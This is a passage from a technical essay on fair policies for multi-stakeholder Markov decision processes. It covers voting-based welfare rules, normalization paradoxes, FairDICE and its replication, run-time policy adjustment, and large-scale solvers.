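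Approval voting is harder because the planner must choose whose floors to meet, so the mixed-integer program has one yes-or-no variable per stakeholder. Alamdari and colleagues prove that plurality is hard by turning a graph into an MDP. Each edge becomes a state where the action picks one of the edge's two endpoints, and each vertex is a stakeholder who wants to be picked every time. Two stakeholders who share an edge cannot both get their best value, so the largest group that can be fully satisfied is the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Finding that set is a well-known hard problem.

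For Borda count, each Fᵢ is convex up to the most common value and concave above it. If the best policy gives everyone at least their most common value, the program is convex. Otherwise, the planner can round the values to multiples of ε and use 1/ε binary variables per stakeholder.

All four rules except plurality need the volumes. A randomized algorithm by Dyer, Frieze and Kannan approximates the volume of a polytope in polynomial time. For both the veto core and quantile fairness, the number of these estimates needed per agent grows only logarithmically with the desired precision. In their experiments, Alamdari and colleagues instead sampled 500,000 random policies and fitted an S-shaped curve to each agent's returns. With 243 states, 6 actions and 10 agents, this took up to two hours on 20 parallel processes, and each voting rule then took less than ten minutes. They say that going beyond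 thousands of agents, states and actions will require better algorithms.

These percentages also depend on how we sample policies. If we draw the crew's two moving probabilities uniformly, 26% of the policies give stakeholder 1 more than half of the best possible value, and 21% do so for stakeholder 2. If we sample uniformly from the polytope, the share is 25% for each.

### The warehouse experiment

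The test environment has five warehouses, each of which is normal, risky or in an incident. An inspector can visit at most one warehouse per step, which returns it to normal. An unvisited warehouse moves to the next stage with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Each agent cares about certain warehouses and loses points when one of them has an incident. The researchers multiplied each agent's losses by a random factor, so with ten agents, one agent's losses could be 40 times another's.

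The experiments use ten random instances of two settings, one with five agents who each care about a different warehouse and one with ten agents who care about random subsets. Each agent's returns are rescaled so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. A lower Gini index means more equality, and a higher geometric mean means higher Nash welfare.

| Rule | Gini index, 5 agents | Geometric mean, 5 agents | Gini index, 10 agents | Geometric mean, 10 agents |
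|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw returns | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Leximin on raw returns | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The sum and leximin did badly because the random factors distorted their choices. But neither rule was tried on rescaled returns, so the experiment does not show that a planner needs volumes. A planner could directly maximize the geometric mean of the rescaled returns by solving a convex program, without sampling. By definition, the resulting policy would score at least as high on that mean as the one chosen by Borda count.

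### Copying an action

Suppose the list of actions in B now contains "stay, truck facing north" and "stay, truck facing south", with identical effects and rewards. Nothing of substance has changed, but the polytope gains a dimension, because the time spent staying in B can be split between the two actions. Policies that stay in B longer allow more ways to split it and so take up more volume. With y = V₂/1.8, the ranks become

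```
F₁ = 1 − (1 − V₁)³
F₂ = 3y² − 2y³
```

The old compromise, (0.5, 0.9), is now better than 87.5% of policies for stakeholder 1 but only 50% for stakeholder 2. Quantile fairness therefore selects (0.35, 1.17) instead, and the crew leaves A with probability 16% per step rather than 9%. Borda count now selects (1/3, 1.2), as Nash welfare does when B's residents count as two stakeholders. In this example, c copies of the action have the same effect on Borda count as raising V₂ to the power c in the Nash product. With nine copies, stakeholder 1 gets only 0.1 under Borda count, so whoever writes the list of actions can decide the outcome.

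Voting theorists know this problem from elections with near-identical candidates. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out that ordinary Borda count and the standard method of training language models on human comparisons are both sensitive to such clones. They propose giving less weight to alternatives that resemble others. The interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* discusses a similar remedy for choosing between moral theories, which is to measure explicitly how much each option counts.

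A planner could merge identical actions before measuring volumes. However, two actions whose rewards differ by 0.001 would still count twice, so a negligible difference in rewards could shift the crew's schedule noticeably. The planner could instead measure volume in the set of achievable value lists (V₁, V₂), which copying an action does not change, but then adding a stakeholder generally changes the ranks for everyone else.

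### Adding an option nobody wants

Range normalization is a simpler way to remove arbitrary units. It rescales each person's values so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds the rescaled values across people. Copying an action does not change the best or worst values, but other irrelevant options can affect the result.

Hall and colleagues give an example with two agents and three outcomes. Outcome x has costs (2, 4), y has costs (4, 2) and z has costs (3, 3). Each agent's costs span a range of 2, so x and y tie when each agent's costs are divided by their range and added up. If the costs of z change to (1, 8), the ranges become 3 and 6. The totals are then 4/3 for x and 5/3 for y, so x wins even though the costs of x and y have not changed.

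The same can happen in the two districts. After range normalization, every policy on the frontier has the same sum. Suppose the crew can also stay in A and block the road, which costs stakeholder 1 one unit per step and helps nobody. Stakeholder 1's range doubles, so each unit of V₁ counts half as much. The best policy is then to leave A at once, and stakeholder 1 loses all service because of an action nobody would choose.

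*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) reports that Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory, called range normalization "extremely unsatisfactory" for this reason. Gonczarowski and Segev measure each person's range only over the Pareto frontier and prove that six axioms lead to this version. Their version ignores the blocked road, but it does not fix the problem in Hall and colleagues' example, because the new z is agent 1's best outcome and so lies on the frontier.

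| Rule | Original example | Second copy of "stay in B" | Option to block the road in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile fairness | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.35, 1.17) | (0.44, 1.00) |
| Borda count | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.33, 1.20) | (0.41, 1.05) |
| Sum, range-normalized | frontier ties | frontier ties | (0, 1.80) |
| Sum, normalized over the frontier | frontier ties | frontier ties | frontier ties |
| Nash, zero at each person's worst policy | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.50, 0.90) | (0, 1.80) |
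| Nash, zero at no service | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.50, 0.90) | (0.50, 0.90) |

When every utility is set to zero at no service, maximizing Nash welfare gives the same compromise in all three cases, but only because everyone accepts no service as the baseline.

### Which dependence is acceptable

A planner who cannot compare utilities and has no baseline must let some irrelevant option affect how others are ranked, since full independence would allow only dictatorship. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) also argues that full independence is too strong. Suppose one person values options f, g and h at 1, 0 and α, and another values them at 0, 1 and α. It seems reasonable for h to come last when α is near 0 and first when α is near 1, but full independence requires the same ranking for every α between 0 and 1.

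Brandl therefore defends a weaker condition, which builds on work by Dhillon and Mertens. It requires that people's preferences about redundant options not affect the choice among the rest. An option is redundant if everyone considers it exactly as good as another that remains available. The best argument for range normalization is Dhillon and Mertens's proof that it is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with their other axioms. A copied action is redundant, so the volume rules violate the condition.

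The argument for using volumes is that they take account of all policies, not only the best and worst. In the road example, stakeholder 1 lost everything under range normalization but 0.06 under quantile fairness. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* criticizes range normalization for ignoring everything between the extremes, which gives too much influence to a moral theory that sorts all options into very good and very bad, compared with one that finds most options similar and a few extreme. The paper argues for equalizing the variance of the values instead, but variance also requires a measure over options. If we use volume as that measure in the two-district example, copying "stay in B" reduces the variance of stakeholder 1's values by about a third and the variance of stakeholder 2's by only a tenth. Equalizing the variances then gives stakeholder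 1 more weight, and the crew never leaves A.

Volumes also avoid a standard objection to Borda count. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend the rule for theories that only rank options but reject it when the sizes of the differences between options are known. In one example, one theory scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 90 and 100. Ordinary Borda count produces a three-way tie, although B is nearly the best under both theories. If the options are actions in a one-state MDP, mixtures of them are also policies. B then beats 90% of the volume under each theory, and the volume version of Borda count chooses it.

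Some planners normalize utilities without reference to the available policies. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a vector of weights on features of an outcome, scales each vector to length one and averages them. Adding or copying policies does not affect these weights, but changing a feature's units can change the stakeholders' relative influence. For example, measuring survival in months instead of years divides each weight on survival by 12 before scaling.

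## FairDICE and optimistic planning: fair policies when the model is unknown

All the programs so far take the transition probabilities as given, because they are coefficients in the flow equations. A planner who doesn't know them has to estimate them by trying out policies or using records of past decisions. Estimation errors affect every stakeholder's value, and some welfare functions magnify these errors.

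### Planning over a confidence set

Suppose a move from A to B in the two-district example sometimes fails and leaves the crew in A. The planner doesn't know the success probability q. After five successes in ten attempts, the estimate is 0.5, but any q between 0.2 and 0.8 is plausible. The models with these values of q form a confidence set, which contains the true model with high probability and shrinks as the planner collects more data.

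An optimistic planner chooses the policy and the plausible model that together give the highest welfare, then runs that policy. For Nash welfare, the chosen model has q = 0.8, and the crew leaves A with probability 11% per step. If q is really 0.5, the forecast product is 0.439 and the actual product is 0.393, while the best policy would give 0.409. The loss of 0.016 is smaller than the forecast error of 0.046. The loss cannot exceed the forecast error whenever the true model is in the set of plausible models, because the forecast is then at least as high as the best achievable welfare. A large forecast error also means that the policy often visits places where the estimates are poor, and those visits improve the estimates.

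The difficulty is that the flow equations now contain P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s, a), a product of two unknowns. Ju and colleagues make this product a single unknown, the frequency of taking action a in state s and then arriving in s′:

```
z(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s, a)
```

A limit on a transition probability is then a limit on a ratio, which becomes linear in the same way as a minimum approval rate in lending. If P̂ is the estimate and c its margin of error, the constraints are

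```
(P̂ − c) · Σ over y of z(s, a, y)  ≤  z(s, a, s′)  ≤  (P̂ + c) · Σ over y of z(s, a, y)
```

In the example, the occupancy of successful moves must be between 0.2 and 0.8 times that of all moves. The flow equations are also linear in z, so planning over the whole confidence set is a convex program. If the rewards are also unknown, the planner sets each one to the top of its plausible range, because higher rewards never lower welfare. But with 20 states and 3 actions, the number of unknowns per step rises from 60 to 1,200.

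Mandal and Gan instead let every action include a choice of a plausible transition distribution, which gives infinitely many unknowns. They can still solve the dual in polynomial time for max-min and Nash welfare. For Gini welfare, it is faster to add the compact constraints from the machine-repair case to Ju and colleagues' program.

### Regret, and how much of it is units

Regret is the total welfare lost over T episodes compared with running the best policy every time. Mandal and Gan consider episodes of H steps without discounting. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no stakeholder's value exceeds H. For S states, A actions and n stakeholders, they give these bounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

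| Welfare | Regret of the optimistic planner, at most | Regret of any learner on the hardest MDP, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | n · Hⁿ⁺¹ · S · √(AT) | n · (H/2)ⁿ · √(SAT) |
| Max-min and Gini | H² · S · √(AT) | √(HSAT) |

Every bound grows with √T, so the planner's average loss per episode goes to zero. But with ten steps and five stakeholders, the factor nHⁿ⁺¹ is five million, while H² is 100. Both Nash bounds grow exponentially with n, but they differ by a factor of 2ⁿH√S.

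Most of this growth comes from the units. Mandal and Gan point out that a product of n values, each up to H, can itself reach Hⁿ. If we divide every value by H, the upper bounds become nHS√(AT) for Nash welfare and HS√(AT) for max-min. With the same numbers, the factors are then 50 and 10. The lower bound's proof uses MDPs in which all stakeholders want the same thing and the best policy's welfare is about (H/2)ⁿ. As a proportion of that welfare, the lower bound grows only linearly with n. It therefore doesn't show that compromise is exponentially hard to learn.

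Dividing by Hⁿ can make the upper bound look better than it is, though. If only one of five stakeholders can receive a reward at each step, the best product is (H/5)⁵, which is 3,125 times smaller than H⁵. An error that looks negligible next to H⁵ can then be as large as the best achievable product.

Ju and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring welfare as a sum of logarithms. An average regret of 0.01 then corresponds to a product about 1% below the best, whatever the units. The main term of their bound is nH²S√(AT)/ε, where n is the number of stakeholders and ε is a lower bound on every stakeholder's value under every policy. This term grows only linearly with n, but it becomes useless as ε approaches zero, because a small error in a tiny value is a large relative error. In the two-district example, ε is zero because the crew may never visit B. Learning Nash welfare is therefore hard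 mainly because some stakeholders may end up with almost nothing, and the number of stakeholders matters much less than Hⁿ suggests.

Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) face the same obstacle in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning*. Their guarantee requires a limit on how fast welfare can change with any one value. The geometric mean has no such limit near zero. For example, increasing x from 0 to 0.0001 raises the geometric mean of x and 1 from 0 to 0.01. For max-min and Gini welfare, their algorithm either explores or announces a policy at each step. With high probability, every announced policy is close to optimal, and the number of exploration steps is polynomial in the size of the MDP and grows with the logarithm of the number of stakeholders.

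The algorithm outputs whole policies because a single action cannot be judged right or wrong on its own. For example, when the best policy leaves A with probability 1/11, neither leaving nor staying is a mistake. Cousins and colleagues also show why stakeholders should not take turns exploring for themselves. Suppose three actions give two stakeholders rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 2/3). Each stakeholder soon settles on the action that gives them 1, and neither learns much about the third action, which is the best compromise.

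For max-min welfare, Mandal and Gan can reduce the regret bound by a factor of H if regret is measured only on each stakeholder's total over all episodes. If a crew never leaves A in nine episodes out of 14 and leaves immediately in the other five, both districts average 9/14, the max-min optimum. The crew has no regret by this weaker measure, even though in each episode one of the two districts gets nothing.

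### When there are only records

In medicine, for example, a planner may have to learn from past treatments without trying new ones. Optimism is then a mistake, because no new data will correct an overestimate. Ju and colleagues instead reduce each reward by a margin for uncertainty in the reward and in the transitions that follow. They then solve the usual convex program with the estimated transition probabilities, and the resulting values are underestimates with high probability.

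For the sum of logarithms, the welfare lost is at most 2n/ε times the total margin that the best fair policy would encounter during a run. The records therefore need to cover only the states and actions that this policy uses. If they come from a crew that never left A, they contain no data on moving, so the margin for moving is as large as it can be and the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

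This method needs a table of all states. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can use neural networks instead. The paper describes it as the first to maximize welfare from a fixed dataset, but Ju and colleagues had already done so for finite MDPs in 2023, and FairDICE adds a way to scale to larger problems.

### How FairDICE works

Let μ_D be the occupancy measure of the recorded data. FairDICE starts from the convex program for welfare and adds a penalty for moving away from the data:

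```
maximize    Σᵢ u(kᵢ) − β · Σ over (s, a) of μ_D(s, a) · f( μ(s, a) / μ_D(s, a) )
subject to  kᵢ = Vᵢ(μ)   for every stakeholder i
            flow equations, μ ≥ 0
```

For Nash welfare, u is the logarithm, and other α-fair functions also work. f is strictly convex with f(1) = 0, for example f(x) = (x − 1)²/2. β sets the strength of the penalty.

The correction ratio w(s, a) = μ(s, a)/μ_D(s, a) is above 1 for state-action pairs that the new policy should visit more often than they appear in the data. Stakeholder i's value under the new policy is the average of w · rᵢ over the records, so the planner can estimate it without running the policy. The extra variables kᵢ keep this average outside the logarithm, because single records don't give an unbiased estimate of the logarithm of an average.

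The next step is the Lagrangian, with a multiplier λᵢ for each equation kᵢ = Vᵢ(μ) and a multiplier ν(s) for each flow equation. Collecting the terms that contain w gives

```
e(s, a) = Σᵢ λᵢ rᵢ(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) ν(s′) − ν(s)

L = (1 − γ) · Σ over s of ρ(s) ν(s)
    + average over the data of [ w · e − β f(w) ]
    + Σᵢ [ u(kᵢ) − λᵢ kᵢ ]
```

ν(s) acts as the value of state s for the weighted reward Σ λᵢrᵢ, and e(s, a) measures how far the value of action a is above or below ν(s). For fixed multipliers, the best w and kᵢ have simple formulas. With the quadratic f, w = max(0, 1 + e/β), so good actions get more weight and very bad ones get none. For Nash welfare, λᵢ = 1/kᵢ, which is the same implicit weight as in the Frank-Wolfe method.

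Substituting these formulas leaves a function of ν and λ to minimize:

```
(1 − γ) · Σ over s of ρ(s) ν(s)
+ average over the data of β f*(e/β)
− Σᵢ ( log λᵢ + 1 )
```

where f*(y) is the maximum of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0. Each stakeholder adds only one number, λᵢ, to what the method has to learn. In a finite MDP, the planner multiplies μ_D by the ratios and recovers the policy by division. In a large one, a neural network represents ν, and a second network learns the policy by weighted imitation, maximizing the average of w · log π(a | s) over the records.

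Suppose the records in the two-district example come from a crew that leaves A with probability 1/41 and never returns. With the quadratic penalty and exact data, FairDICE gives these Nash policies:

| β | Values (V₁, V₂) | Probability of leaving A |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded policy | (0.80, 0.36) | 2.4% |
| 10 | (0.76, 0.44) | 3.1% |
| 1 | (0.63, 0.67) | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | (0.52, 0.86) | 8.4% |
| No penalty | (0.50, 0.90) | 9.1% |

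At β = 1, the correction ratio is 0.78 for staying in A and 1.87 both for moving and for staying in B. The weights λ are 1.60 and 1.49. The penalty also removes the tie between frontier policies. Kim and colleagues prove that maximizing the return under the learned weights, with the same penalty, gives exactly the FairDICE policy.

That proof is about the exact program. Unlike Ju and colleagues, Kim and colleagues do not bound the welfare lost through sampling error. If a network represents ν, a global optimum is no longer guaranteed, so training may stop at the wrong weights. For large problems, the method also replaces the average over s′ with one recorded next state, which biases the second term upward when transitions are random, because f* is convex.

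No choice of β makes up for missing data, because μ is zero wherever μ_D is zero, whatever the ratio. If the records come from a crew that never left A, stakeholder 2's value is zero under every policy the program allows, so the Nash objective has no finite maximum.

### The experiments and the replication

Kim and colleagues first tested FairDICE in a maze with three goals, one per objective, with data from 300 runs of a random policy. They measured fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when all n objectives have equal returns and 1/n when only one has any return. Maximizing the sum of returns gave a total of 0.086 and a Jain index of 0.50. Maximizing Nash welfare gave a total about 5% lower, 0.082, and an index of 0.996.

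The larger tests used D4MORL, a collection of recorded runs of simulated robots with two or three objectives, such as speed and energy efficiency. The three baselines imitate the data according to preference weights given as input. Kim and colleagues tried 30 sets of weights for each two-objective task. FairDICE matched or exceeded the baselines' best Nash welfare without searching over weights, and its results appeared stable for β between 0.0001 and 1.

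These robot results did not come from FairDICE. Adema, Galliamov and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] FairDICE*, found that the code multiplied every correction ratio by every action's log-probability instead of matching them in pairs. For two records with ratios 0.5 and 1.5 and log-probabilities x and y, the correct sum is 0.5x + 1.5y, but the code computed 2x + 2y. All records therefore had equal weight, and the program imitated the data. Neither β nor the welfare weights could affect the policy, which explains the apparent stability. Kim and colleagues confirmed the error and said they were revising the paper.

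Imitation probably did well for reasons unrelated to fairness. Adema and colleagues suggest that the policies that generated the data behave similarly, even though they serve different preferences. The lower-quality datasets add random noise to expert actions, and a network that learns the average action removes much of that noise.

With the error fixed, FairDICE's results depend heavily on β, and at most values it does worse than plain imitation. A β of about 0.1 often works, but Adema and colleagues found no rule for choosing β that holds across tasks. After tuning, FairDICE was about as good as imitation on most datasets and clearly better on one, the expert data for a running robot called HalfCheetah. But tuning requires trying policies in the environment, which learning from records is supposed to avoid.

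Adema and colleagues reproduced the maze results with the original code, which stores the policy as a table and uses a convex solver. Their own earlier version, which used a neural network, reached a Jain index of at most 0.86, even with better data. The maze results are therefore good evidence for the convex program but provide little evidence about the neural version.

FairDICE can handle many stakeholders, but it only partly corrects for unfairness in its data. When 80% of the recorded goal visits went to one goal, the Jain index peaked at 0.7 to 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for balanced data. In a simulated society of 100 people, FairDICE came close to a policy designed to be fair when it learned from random decisions, but not when it learned from biased ones.

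In a mining game with image input, the sum of logarithms was 1.24 in the data and 4.23 for the best FairDICE policy. But setting β to 100, which keeps the policy close to plain imitation, gave 4.05, so most of the improvement had little to do with the welfare weights.

### Adjusting a trained policy at run time

Retraining for every new idea of fairness is expensive. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, leave a trained policy π unchanged and adjust its action probabilities while it runs:

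```
π′(a | s, R)  ∝  π(a | s) · exp( η · Q(s, R, a) )
```

R is the list of rewards each stakeholder has received so far, η sets the strength of the adjustment, and Q predicts how much action a will add to Gini welfare by the end of the run. A separate network learns Q from runs of the original policy with some random actions mixed in. The method works only if the system can observe each stakeholder's reward separately.

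The formula is optimal for a simplified problem where the adjusted policy must stay close to the original and is judged in the states the original visits. It amounts to one step of policy improvement and does not guarantee the fairest policy. Siddique and colleagues say they maximize the welfare of expected returns, but their theorem covers the average welfare of actual returns. As the bus example showed, these two objectives can favor different policies.

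The adjustment cannot introduce an action that the original policy never takes. In the two-district example, a policy trained on the sum leaves A at once. If its probability of staying is zero, it remains zero for any η. If the probability is 1%, raising it to the Nash rule's 10/11 requires multiplying the odds of staying by 990.

In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted policies protected the smaller population best, even compared with policies trained for Gini welfare. The other two tests, a maze with three resources and a field with four crops, were much less favorable. These are the results for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm:

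| Policy | Maze, total | Maze, lowest objective | Crops, total | Crops, lowest objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 290 | 0.03 | 700 | 0.01 |
| Adjusted at run time | 296 | 0.22 | 804 | 0.03 |
| Trained for Gini welfare | 280 | 57 | 483 | 52 |

Siddique and colleagues emphasize that the adjustment makes returns less unequal and raises the total. But the lowest return stays close to zero, while Gini training raises it above 50. Gini training is not reliable either, since the lowest crop return stayed below 0.1 with two other algorithms. The original policies may hardly ever take the actions that serve the neglected objectives, which would limit how much reweighting can help them. A planner can check this before deployment from the probabilities the original policy gives to those actions.

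## Splitting solvers and reduced programs: models too large to enumerate

Even a planner who knows every transition probability may be unable to write the program down. The program has one unknown per state-action pair, and the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no feature in the state description. Fifty such features give 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵. With two actions, storing one number per pair takes 18 petabytes, not counting the transition probabilities.

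*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that linear programming solves a known MDP in time polynomial in the length of its description. But that description lists every state, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of features. A model with 50 features can have 10¹⁵ states, so even an algorithm polynomial in the number of states is far too slow.

Some large models split into nearly independent parts, like the fleet of machines. For the others, the planner can solve the full program with faster software, if it fits in memory, or solve a smaller program for an approximate answer.

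### Alternating between dynamics and constraints

Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, speed up the full program by handling the flow equations and the constraints separately. Their method keeps a list of numbers w, one per state-action pair and all zero at first, and repeats three steps:

```
μ  ←  the point of the occupancy polytope that maximizes
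      Σ r·μ − (1/2σ) · (squared distance from μ to w)
z  ←  the point nearest to 2μ − w that satisfies the constraints
w  ←  w + z − μ
```

The first step leaves out the constraints, and the second leaves out the dynamics. The third adds up the differences between their results, which pushes the next μ toward satisfying the constraints. If some policy satisfies the constraints, μ and z converge to the same optimal point. The number σ sets how much the first step favors reward over closeness to w.

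In the two-district example with a floor of 0.4 for stakeholder 1, the constraint step raises the occupancy of staying in A to 0.4 if it is lower and changes nothing else. With σ = 1, stakeholder 1's value over the first eight rounds is 0.01, 0, 0, 0.21, 0.41, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.43. From the twelfth round on, it stays within 0.005 of the floor. For staying in A, the difference between w and μ, divided by σ, converges to the floor's multiplier, 0.8. Unlike in dual ascent, the latest policy converges, because the squared distance breaks the tie along the frontier.

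Both steps take little computation. The dynamics step alternates between solving linear equations for the state values, as in ordinary policy evaluation, and setting negative occupancies to zero. The equations have the same matrix every time, so it needs to be factorized only once. In practice, two of these passes per round are enough. For linear constraints, the projection reduces to a small problem with one unknown per constraint.

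Grontas and colleagues tested the method on random MDPs with 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and 10 random linear constraints. They compared it with Gurobi, a commercial solver, and with a method that adjusts multipliers and solves an ordinary MDP each time. These are the times in seconds on a laptop when each action can lead to half of all states:

| States | Splitting | Gurobi | Multiplier method |
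|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 2.96 | 3.22 |
| 3,000 | 4.98 | 118 | 30.5 |
| 5,000 | 10.6 | 757 | 86.3 |

When each action could lead to only 5% of the states, Gurobi took 72 seconds to solve the largest problem and the splitting method took 12. The splitting method's objective was typically 1% to 5% worse than Gurobi's, so its speed is an advantage only if medium accuracy is enough. The method also handles curved constraints, such as a limit on how far the occupancies can be from a given policy's. With that constraint, it solved the largest dense problem in 10 seconds, while the conic solver SCS took 985 seconds and Gurobi ran out of memory.

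If no policy satisfies the constraints, w keeps changing, and its change per iteration converges to the smallest shift of the constraints that would make them achievable. The occupancies approach the point of the polytope nearest to the constraints. In a 25 × 25 grid with obstacles, a very strict collision limit and a loose limit on path length produced a policy that avoided the obstacles but seldom reached the destination. With a tighter path limit, the policy appeared to randomize between an unsafe route to the destination and wandering in a safe area.

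Such a policy can help diagnose a conflict between guarantees, but it should not be taken as a fair compromise, because "nearest" refers to distance between occupancies. Suppose stakeholder 1 is guaranteed a value of 0.5 and stakeholder 2 a value of 1.2, and no policy can meet both guarantees. The nearest occupancy measure gives them 0.43 and 1.03. This policy does not depend on the units used for stakeholder 2's rewards, but it also does not account for how important each guarantee is, even if someone's life depends on one of them.

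### What graphics processors can do

The largest of those test problems had 50,000 unknowns, and general linear-programming solvers now handle far larger ones. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) surveys solvers built on the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which alternates small steps in the unknowns and the multipliers. The method mainly multiplies a sparse matrix by a vector. Graphics processors (GPUs) do this well because of their parallelism and memory bandwidth, as Lu, Peng and Yang (2025) explain in their paper on the solver *cuPDLPx*.

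Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, spread the matrix and the solution over many machines and solved a program with 13.6 billion unknowns in 1,905 seconds on 76 GPUs. An MDP with 32 yes-or-no features and two actions would give a program of similar size, with 8.6 billion unknowns. With 50 features, the program would have about 260,000 times as many unknowns.

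None of their test problems is an MDP, and the difficulty of a problem depends on more than its number of unknowns. The record problem has about two million equations, while an MDP with as many unknowns and two actions per state has 6.8 billion. The record problem also has only three nonzero coefficients per unknown, which in an MDP would mean that each action leads to about two possible next states. A benchmark based on a tour of 100 million stars has a ratio of unknowns to equations closer to an MDP's, with 1.19 billion unknowns and 163 million equations, and eight GPUs solved it in ten minutes. But a heat-source problem with only 32 million unknowns remained unsolved.

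GPU solvers are not always faster on smaller programs either. *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025) compares five GPU solvers with Gurobi at an accuracy of 10⁻⁸. Gurobi solved one problem in 413 seconds, while four of the GPU solvers reached the five-hour limit. On another problem, Gurobi took 1,862 seconds and every GPU solver finished in under six seconds.

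Splitting also works well on GPUs. *socx* (2026) splits the problem in a similar way for systems with linear dynamics and random disturbances, and runs the projections in parallel. It was up to 98 times faster than the solver MOSEK on a model of a hovering drone. That result doesn't cover finite MDPs, where the dynamics step is different.

Planners can also use solvers for ordinary MDPs, since each round of dual ascent or the Frank-Wolfe method only requires solving an ordinary MDP. In *Inside madupite*, Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues (2025) solved a pendulum problem with 10 million states and 51 actions in under an hour on 32 processor cores. A disease model with a population of a million took less than ten seconds, so solving time depends heavily on the problem's structure. Running 100 rounds could take up to 100 times as long. A model with only 23 yes-or-no features already has roughly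 10 million states.

### Approximating the values

Reduced programs start from the dual of the flow equations, which has one unknown J(s) per state and one inequality per state-action pair:

```
minimize    Σ over s of ρ(s) J(s)
subject to  J(s) ≥ (1 − γ) r(s, a) + γ · Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)
```

Any J that satisfies all the inequalities is at least as high as the best achievable value in every state. An approximate linear program restricts J to weighted sums of k chosen functions of the state, such as the number of broken machines, leaving only k unknowns. Schweitzer and Seidmann proposed this in 1985. Lakshminarayanan, Bhatnagar and Szepesvari (2017), in *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes*, cite de Farias and Van Roy's standard bound, under which the program's solution has an average error of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) if some weighted sum comes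 within ε of the optimal values in every state.

In the two-district example, the multiplier weights give a reward of 1.8 for each step of staying in A and 2 for each step of staying in B. The optimal values are 1.8 starting in A and 2 starting in B. Suppose the planner uses a single constant function, so J must be the same in both districts. The program then returns J = 2. The best constant, 1.9, is within 0.1 of both optimal values, so the theorem bounds the error by 2, but the actual error at A is 0.2.

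Such an overestimate is still useful because, by weak duality, it gives an upper limit on the sum of the two values. With a floor of 0.4 for stakeholder 1, the limit is 2 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.68, while the true optimum is 1.48. A planner who has found a policy by any method can compare its sum with this limit.

The program still has one inequality per state-action pair. If each feature depends on few others, planners can sometimes search for violated inequalities without listing them all. Otherwise they can sample inequalities at random, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that the known error bound assumes an idealized sampling distribution related to the optimal policy's visits, which are not known in advance. They instead replace the inequalities with a small number of weighted sums of them and prove a bound for that version. Sampling and weighted sums both loosen the constraints,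 so J can fall below the true optimum and is no longer a valid upper limit.

### Occupancies that no policy has

Constraints concern occupancies, so it seems natural to approximate those directly. In *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Malek (2014) write the occupancies as a weighted sum of a few chosen patterns. A few weights may not be able to satisfy one flow equation per state exactly, so they allow violations and penalize them. The recovered policy's cost approaches the best in the comparison class, and the computation required does not depend on the number of states. In *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2019) extend the bounds to discounted costs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues list demanding conditions for the 2014 result, including that the process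 must quickly forget its starting state under every policy. These bounds cover only a single total cost, so they do not guarantee a separate floor for each stakeholder.

A policy can miss a floor badly even when its occupancies almost satisfy the flow equations. Suppose a planner merges districts A and B into one state. The reduced program can then put an occupancy of 0.4 on staying in A, 0.6 on staying in B and none on moving. The values appear to be (0.4, 1.2), which no policy can achieve. Dividing each occupancy by the total for its district gives the policy "always stay", and since the crew starts in A, the real values are (1, 0). Stakeholder 2 gets nothing instead of 1.2, although each original flow equation is off by only 0.06.

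An error in a flow equation acts like probability that appears or disappears at a state. The process carries it forward, and it shrinks only by the factor γ at each step. If the errors add up to δ in absolute value, the reported occupancies and the recovered policy's true ones therefore differ by at most

```
δ · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ / (1 − γ)
```

in total. In the example, δ is 0.12 and the limit is 1.2. The actual difference is also 1.2, because an occupancy of 0.6 moves from B to A. What counts is the sum of the errors, so a solver tolerance that looks negligible for one equation can be far too loose for a billion of them.

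Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Concave Utility Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, address the same gap when learning from samples. The computed occupancies can satisfy the constraints while the recovered policy violates them. The paper tightens every constraint by a small margin and proves that the policy then meets the original ones. This requires that some policy satisfy all the constraints with slack, and the number of samples still grows with the number of state-action pairs.

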